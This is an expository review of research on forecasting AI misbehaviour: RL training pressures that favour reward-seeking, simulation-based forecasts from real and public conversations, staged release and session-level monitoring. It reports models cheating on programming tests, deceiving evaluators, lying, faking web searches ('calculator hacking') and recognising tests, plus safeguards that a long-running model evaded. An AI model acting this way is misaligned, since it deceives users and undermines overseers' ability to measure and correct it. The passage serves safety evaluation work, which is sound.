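Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to identify which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

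If a model makes 10,000 practice attempts spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, it gets 1,000 attempts at learning the tricks of each kind. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets only 10 attempts at each. In both cases, it can use all 10,000 attempts to practise working out what the grader wants. More varied training should therefore favour this general habit over tricks specific to one kind of task. If this prediction holds for frontier models, developers could use it to anticipate the habit before they train a model.

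The last few years show that simply extending a trend can mislead. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, recalls worrying signs in early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, o1 was often deceptive in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. Many later models did better on such tests, and Leike thinks that aligning models increasingly looks solvable. Developers change the training in response to bad results, so forecasting how models will behave partly depends on predicting what developers will do.

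### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues have published the most informative comparison of forecasts with outcomes. OpenAI presented an early version of their method in December 2025. They take real conversations with the current model, remove everything after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which they compare with the share found by the same check on real conversations after release.

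The method correctly predicted whether rates would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 categories of forbidden content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right for 7 of the 13. The new method also largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

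Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, though they had updated their software after the model's release. They compared these simulation-based forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. Simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Overall, it was no better than assuming no change.

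This result is partly disappointing for the method, but it is also evidence against the argument that faster growth makes behaviour harder to foresee. Many behaviours changed little from one version to the next, as one would expect if the steps between releases are small. A sensible forecaster might start from the old rate and depart from it only when the simulation shows a large difference, though that rule would need to be tested separately on a later model.

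The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between their test system and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The method would have caught this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, but they only worked this out afterwards.

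Agents are harder to simulate, because their tools act on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools' replies, and gave it the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, and records of past replies. Another model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 11.6% without those aids.

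Outsiders can't see a company's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, forecast misbehaviour rates from about 100,000 public ones that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the actual rates on average. Errors were around 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, probably because short chats from 2023 contain little that resembles an agent's work.

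Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. The method could also miss rare disasters, since a million simulated conversations would probably not include a failure that happens once in 10 million. It has therefore done well where steps were small and failures fairly common, which is not the situation that worries people most about fast growth.

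### Limited release and later observation

When developers can't forecast a model's behaviour well, they can try to discover problems early, while few people depend on the model. OpenAI did this with its long-running model. After the failures during limited use, the company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Several weeks after restoring limited access, the company had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

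That is a short record, and the company was assessing itself. thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, credits OpenAI for the pause but argues that staged release works only if developers use it to find the underlying problem. If they patch one failure after another, the cause remains and may reappear in a form the patches don't cover. In this case OpenAI did find at least one cause. The model got worse at remembering its instructions during long sessions, and training it to remember them kept its behaviour within bounds for longer.

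A limited release also takes time, and the faster growth is, the further a company that waits will fall behind any competitor that doesn't. Three months of restricted use is less than half of a seven-month doubling time, but most of a 3.6-month one.

Observation can continue after a full release. OpenAI has used AI reviewers to look for misbehaviour in millions of conversations. They found problems that users had complained about, problems that showed only in a subtle change of tone, and some that users apparently could not notice. This method detects problems only after they have occurred, too late for the people in those conversations. But the next version will usually resemble the current one, so developers can add the findings to its tests and use the measured rates to check which earlier forecasts were right.
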